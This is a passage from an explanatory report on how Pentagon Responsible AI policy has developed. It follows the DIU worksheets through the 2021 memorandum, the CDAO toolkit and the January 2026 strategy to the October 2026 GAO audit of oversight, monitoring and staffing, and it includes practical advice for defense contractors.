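DIU claims that vendors with a solid grasp of Responsible AI also performed better overall. It gave no figures and did not explain how it rated either quality. If the same staff judged both, a good impression of a company could have raised both ratings. Eleven cases would also leave much uncertainty. Even a fairly strong correlation of 0.6, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.88.

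The claim could still help DIU choose vendors, even if knowing about Responsible AI doesn't improve performance. Good engineers may be good at both Responsible AI and building systems that perform well, in which case a strong Responsible AI strategy would help DIU find them. The signal will probably weaken once bidders learn that a strategy earns points and hire someone to write one.

DIU said in the review that it intended to continue and expand the work. It has no known review of the guidelines for any later year, and no known public statement that its projects still use the worksheets. DIU's *FY 2023 Annual Report* covers 90 new prototype contracts and describes AI projects that moved into production, but doesn't mention the guidelines or Responsible AI. The March 2026 solicitation procedure doesn't mention them either. In December 2026, DIU's web page for companies, *Find the Right Path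 to Working With DIU*, directed bidders to that procedure and to advice on writing a brief, but didn't mention the worksheets.

Some of the guidelines' ideas still appear in DIU work that doesn't mention them. In June 2026 DIU announced *Project Spectrum Strike*, a prize competition for AI agents that would process military requests to use radio frequencies. The announcement includes a baseline (approval can take 75 to 180 days), a target of less than five days, and a requirement that the software miss no critical interference with flight safety. A team could copy these into a planning worksheet. But DIU did not ask entrants for harms modeling or refer them to the guidelines.

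DIU may still use the worksheets, because a statement of work can include them without any public trace. The Pentagon's later toolkit builds on them, but that doesn't show whether DIU's contracts include them. The same difficulty arises in other countries. Goussac and Boulanin, who reviewed policy documents and interviewed officials, found it hard to establish how governments apply their responsible AI commitments when they buy military systems. A company bidding for a DIU project today should ask the program manager whether the worksheets apply, and have the answer written into the statement of work.

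## How later Pentagon policy used and changed the approach

A successful Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) prototype passes to a military service, agency or command, which has to follow department-wide policy on AI. That policy began six months before DIU published its worksheets and developed separately from them.

### The 2021 memorandum and the Pathway

On 26 May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed the five principles and told the whole department how to put them into practice. Her memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), covers AI of any scale, in business software as well as in autonomous systems for combat. It has six tenets:

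- Governance: the department and each of its components need a structure for oversight and accountability.
- Warfighter trust: the people who use AI need training, and testing should include real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: the department should manage risk from the start of a purchase to the end of the product's life.
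- Requirements validation: officials should write Responsible AI into the requirements for a system.
- Ecosystem: the department should work with industry, universities, other agencies and allies.
- Workforce: the department should recruit, train and keep people who understand Responsible AI.

The requirements tenet applies earlier in a project than DIU's worksheets do. By the time a vendor sees the planning worksheet, the military partner has already described what it wants. The vendor can question that description, but changing it is easier before anyone has bid.

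Hicks also set up a Responsible AI Working Council of colonels and civilians of equal rank. Its members came from the services, the Joint Staff and offices such as those of the general counsel and the inspector general. She gave the council 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to finish an implementation plan. The department published the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months after the deadline.

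The Pathway has 64 lines of effort, each assigned to a part of the department. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides policy and guidance. The components, meaning the services, agencies and commands, carry out the work and find the staff and money for it. Two teams with the same guidance can therefore get very different amounts of help. The CDAO replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. Officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort completed was the appointment of Responsible AI leads in the components, so it helps a project team to find out early who holds that post in its component.

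### What the toolkit took from DIU

CDAO released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (ExecutiveGov, 2023) calls it a key deliverable of the Pathway. The toolkit's sources include DIU's worksheets, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the IEEE 7000 engineering standard, according to *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024) by Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, and Hanna. The toolkit combines a guide to risk (DAGR), a set of assessment questions for each stage of a project (SHIELD) and a searchable database of more than 70 tools and resources.

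The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines and the Department of Defense's later toolkit both start by defining the task and looking for possible harm, but the toolkit's risk assessment is much broader. *SHIELD Ideation*, the part of the toolkit for early planning, covers effects on the environment, the economy, political structures and allied countries. For each risk, the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it, then estimates how much risk would remain.

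The team then writes statements of concern, which are short descriptions of issues to track for the life of the system. Each one has an estimated impact and likelihood, a priority and a proposed remedy. In the hypothetical pump project, one might read: "The repair logs show replacements, not faults, so the model may learn the replacement schedule. This is likely and serious. We propose inspecting 200 removed pumps before training." A good DIU planning worksheet would contain the same information. The toolkit improves on it by having the team update the statement at later stages, so an unsolved problem is less likely to be forgotten.

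The toolkit also divides responsibility more finely than DIU's three-party process. Its chart covers more than a dozen roles, from mission commander to data steward, and shows who does each task, who gives final approval, who helps, and whom the team must consult or inform. One person can hold several roles, as would be normal at a small company.

The questions about buying AI go furthest beyond what the worksheets cover. The Department of Defense's *SHIELD Development/Acquisition* includes questions about usage rights, access for auditors and the danger of depending on one vendor's proprietary formats. The team must also establish who is accountable if a purchased system goes wrong in use, and whether both the customer and the vendor have budgeted for monitoring, retraining, audits and the system's retirement.

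The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* is most like DIU's process at deployment. In both, the team checks that the task and data remain valid, that new data has not made the system worse, and that the harms assessment is current. The *Overview* adds checks for new uses of the system and for the loss of human skill. For example, mechanics who follow the morning list for two years may get worse at spotting a bad pump themselves, which would make it harder to switch the system off. The team also sets conditions for retiring the system and reports near misses to a shared repository.

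DIU's 2022 review identified several gaps that it could not close alone. The toolkit addressed some of them.

| Gap DIU reported in 2022 | What the toolkit offers | How far it closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No quick way to match the amount of review to the risk | Filters by role and project stage, including one that shows only the most essential questions | Little. In February 2024, filtering by risk was still a plan. |
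| No guidance on which outside standards to follow | A risk guide aligned with NIST's framework | Partly. The toolkit also draws on several other standards. |
| Vendors without monitoring tools | A database of commercial, government and open-source tools | Partly. A team still has to obtain a tool and make it work. |
| Customers that do not budget for monitoring | A question about whether both sides have budgeted for it | Partly. The question comes with no money. |
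| No audit standards or trained auditors | Questions about audit access and audit budgets | Little. An auditor still needs to know what counts as a pass. |

The added detail takes time. Johnson and Hanna acknowledge that existing assessments can overwhelm a small team and often assume expert knowledge, and they offer the filters as a remedy. They give no estimate of hours to compare with DIU's 6 to 18. They also hoped to track how Responsible AI affects mission success but report no results, so they provide no evidence that the longer process produces better systems than DIU's worksheets.

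### Generative AI and autonomous weapons

In December 2024 CDAO launched a version of the toolkit for generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the new version turns an earlier department memorandum on the risks of generative AI into assessments and tools for project leaders. DIU's worksheets are harder to apply to a general assistant than to a pump model, because the assistant has no single task and therefore no single baseline. A team could complete a separate planning worksheet for each important use.

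The toolkit also covers autonomous weapons, a subject that critics found missing from DIU's guidelines. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Teams must show these officials, among other things, consistency with the five principles. Johnson and Hanna describe the toolkit as a way to show this, and in February 2024 they were planning a dedicated version and mock reviews to refine the paperwork.

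Approval under the directive applies to a particular weapon in particular conditions. According to the toolkit, a variant may need a new review if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. For example, if officials approved an autonomous drone for finding vehicles in open desert and the vendor then retrained it for city streets, the team could not rely on the old approval, however well the new model scored in tests.

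For these weapons, people who want the project to succeed no longer make the decision alone. The review is meant to determine which autonomous weapons the department may build and use, so it does not resolve the objection of those who want governments to ban them.

### The January 2026 strategy

CDAO, the office responsible for the toolkit, had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. It lost some of its standing in August 2025, when the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, who holds that post, has argued that the department has historically used too little AI.

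On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a new AI strategy, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a note for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy and two other memoranda as a coordinated agenda for wartime speed. Hegseth argues in the strategy that military AI is a race and that commercial models improve so fast that the armed forces can't rely on versions that are months old. He concludes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what people intend.

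CDAO must arrange for vendors' latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and the ability to do so becomes a primary criterion for buying models. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements not set by statute. Officials must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and what it does for the mission. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact.

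Parts of Hegseth's policy suit DIU's method. He wants measurable outcomes, feedback from users within days, and one accountable leader for each of his seven flagship projects. A team that has recorded a baseline can show mission impact more convincingly than one that has not. Usage is a worse measure than mission impact because people may use a system heavily when they trust it too much.

The 30-day deadline, which applies to the most advanced commercial models, is harder to reconcile with careful testing. In the pump example, a month of field evidence would prove little, because 40 failures a year is only about three a month. If an update cut the share of failures caught from 80% to 45%, the system would still catch at least two of three about 43% of the time, and nobody would notice anything wrong. Replaying old records through the new model would help if the team had kept them and knew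 which pumps were really faulty.

Hegseth gives no figures for how long reviews delay AI systems or how often they prevent failures. The Pathway assumes the opposite, that people adopt AI faster when they have reason to trust it. GAO similarly considers responsible development critical if service members are to adopt AI quickly and confidently. Eisner reports a more basic objection from AI researchers and international organizations, who argue that unpredictable weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and escalate wars. The argument for speed is serious, because a delay that lets an adversary get ahead could also lead to deaths, but it is strongest for systems whose failures do little damage and are easy to reverse.

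#### What "responsible" now means

The strategy also redefines Responsible AI. Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose usage policies could restrict lawful military applications. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said in a speech on 12 January, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. From then on, responsible AI would mean truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law.

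One of the five principles, "equitable," concerns unintended bias, which can be a purely technical fault. An x-ray model that misses rare conditions, for example, is biased in this sense and also inaccurate. Hegseth linked the word "equitable" to diversity programs and social justice, but the strategy doesn't mention or repeal any of the five principles, so vendors still have good reason to test for such errors. They can report the results as error rates for each group or condition, which would also describe the model's performance truthfully.

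*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed that the Defense Department adopt most of NIST's vocabulary and replace "equitable" with "managing bias", a name that might have avoided some confusion.

Hegseth gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The clause is meant to stop vendors from using their own policies to forbid lawful military uses. It is in tension with the reliable principle, because a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested the system for it. A vendor should therefore list the tested uses and measured error rates in the statement of work, so that a commander doesn't mistake legal permission for evidence that the system works. Hegseth's order refers to contracts and doesn't mention other transaction agreements, which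 DIU uses, so a bidder should ask whether the clause applies.

### What the congressional auditors found

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026, after a Senate committee called for one in a report. It surveyed ten Defense Department components between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the components were the department's five armed services, two intelligence agencies (the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency), two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. DIU was not among them. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

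CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and that the true number was probably higher. The ten projects GAO picked are less than 3% of that total, and GAO warned that its results do not represent the whole department. Even if the choice had been random, a problem found in four of the ten could affect from about 12% to 74% of all projects.

Every component had taken at least one step toward the governance tenet. Nine had set up or started to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. But according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know.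 Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. Still, DIU's experience suggests that a team should settle its monitoring plans early, because monitoring needs money and the right records.

Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operating the system, and four said they had not. By DIU's standard, the four may be more worrying than the six, since a good process finds and records problems, and few military AI systems are likely to have none. Eisner, however, presents the six as a cause for concern.

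Two components described obstacles that project teams could face now. The Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, although Johnson and Hanna had said in 2024 that they planned classified versions of the toolkit. The Air Force respondent said vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. DIU had solved a similar problem with a vendor's trade secrets by asking for metrics instead of source code.

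The Working Council, which was supposed to help components use new guidance, also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including writing the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components said that during the gap they had faced problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting good practices from other components while it built its own oversight structure. The council has resumed its meetings, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that the meetings could lapse again.

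CDAO's Responsible AI Division was authorized to have ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganization. In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway appeared, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

GAO finished its survey five months before the January 2026 strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the weaknesses in the survey answers. The survey also did not measure how the strategy has changed projects since.

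#### Recommendations and response

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, even though the officials expected the vacancies to remain. A GAO representative told Eisner that the department had made neither change by 22 October.

The department has a mixed record on earlier advice. GAO confirmed that it met one recommendation by setting up an annual check on whether its AI strategy needs updating. The department partially agreed with another, to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. It planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. In its October review, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce.

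In a separate GAO review of how agencies buy AI, defense officials told the auditors that department policy did not require them to collect lessons learned. A team that records its near misses is therefore doing more than that policy requires, and may find few records from other teams in the toolkit's shared repositories.

### Whether the guidance is still in force

No known order has withdrawn DIU's guidelines or the toolkit, but neither has the force of law. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told Eisner that the 2021 memorandum behind the toolkit is "not a department instruction" but something the department has signaled that people should implement.

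GAO still described the Pathway's division of duties as current in January 2026, and the department agreed in October to strengthen the council. This is the strongest evidence that the wider policy survives. A Department of the Air Force web page also lists the 2021 memorandum and the Pathway, but it is weaker evidence because it also promotes a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The toolkit's risk guide cites the same order, so at least part of the guide is out of date.

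The guidance could still change without a formal repeal. Hegseth ordered CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with his strategy, and CDAO's policy staff told GAO that they plan to write new policy or adjust existing policy. The Barrier Removal Board can also waive non-statutory requirements, and that power appears broad enough to cover the toolkit and perhaps the weapons reviews under Directive 3000.09, although the strategy mentions neither.

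A project team can best protect itself against changes in guidance through its agreement. If the statement of work requires completed worksheets, monthly error rates and a retest after each model update, those duties remain until both sides agree to change them, even if the department rewrites the guidance they came from. The team should also save a dated copy of the toolkit questions it used, so a later auditor can judge the answers against the right version.
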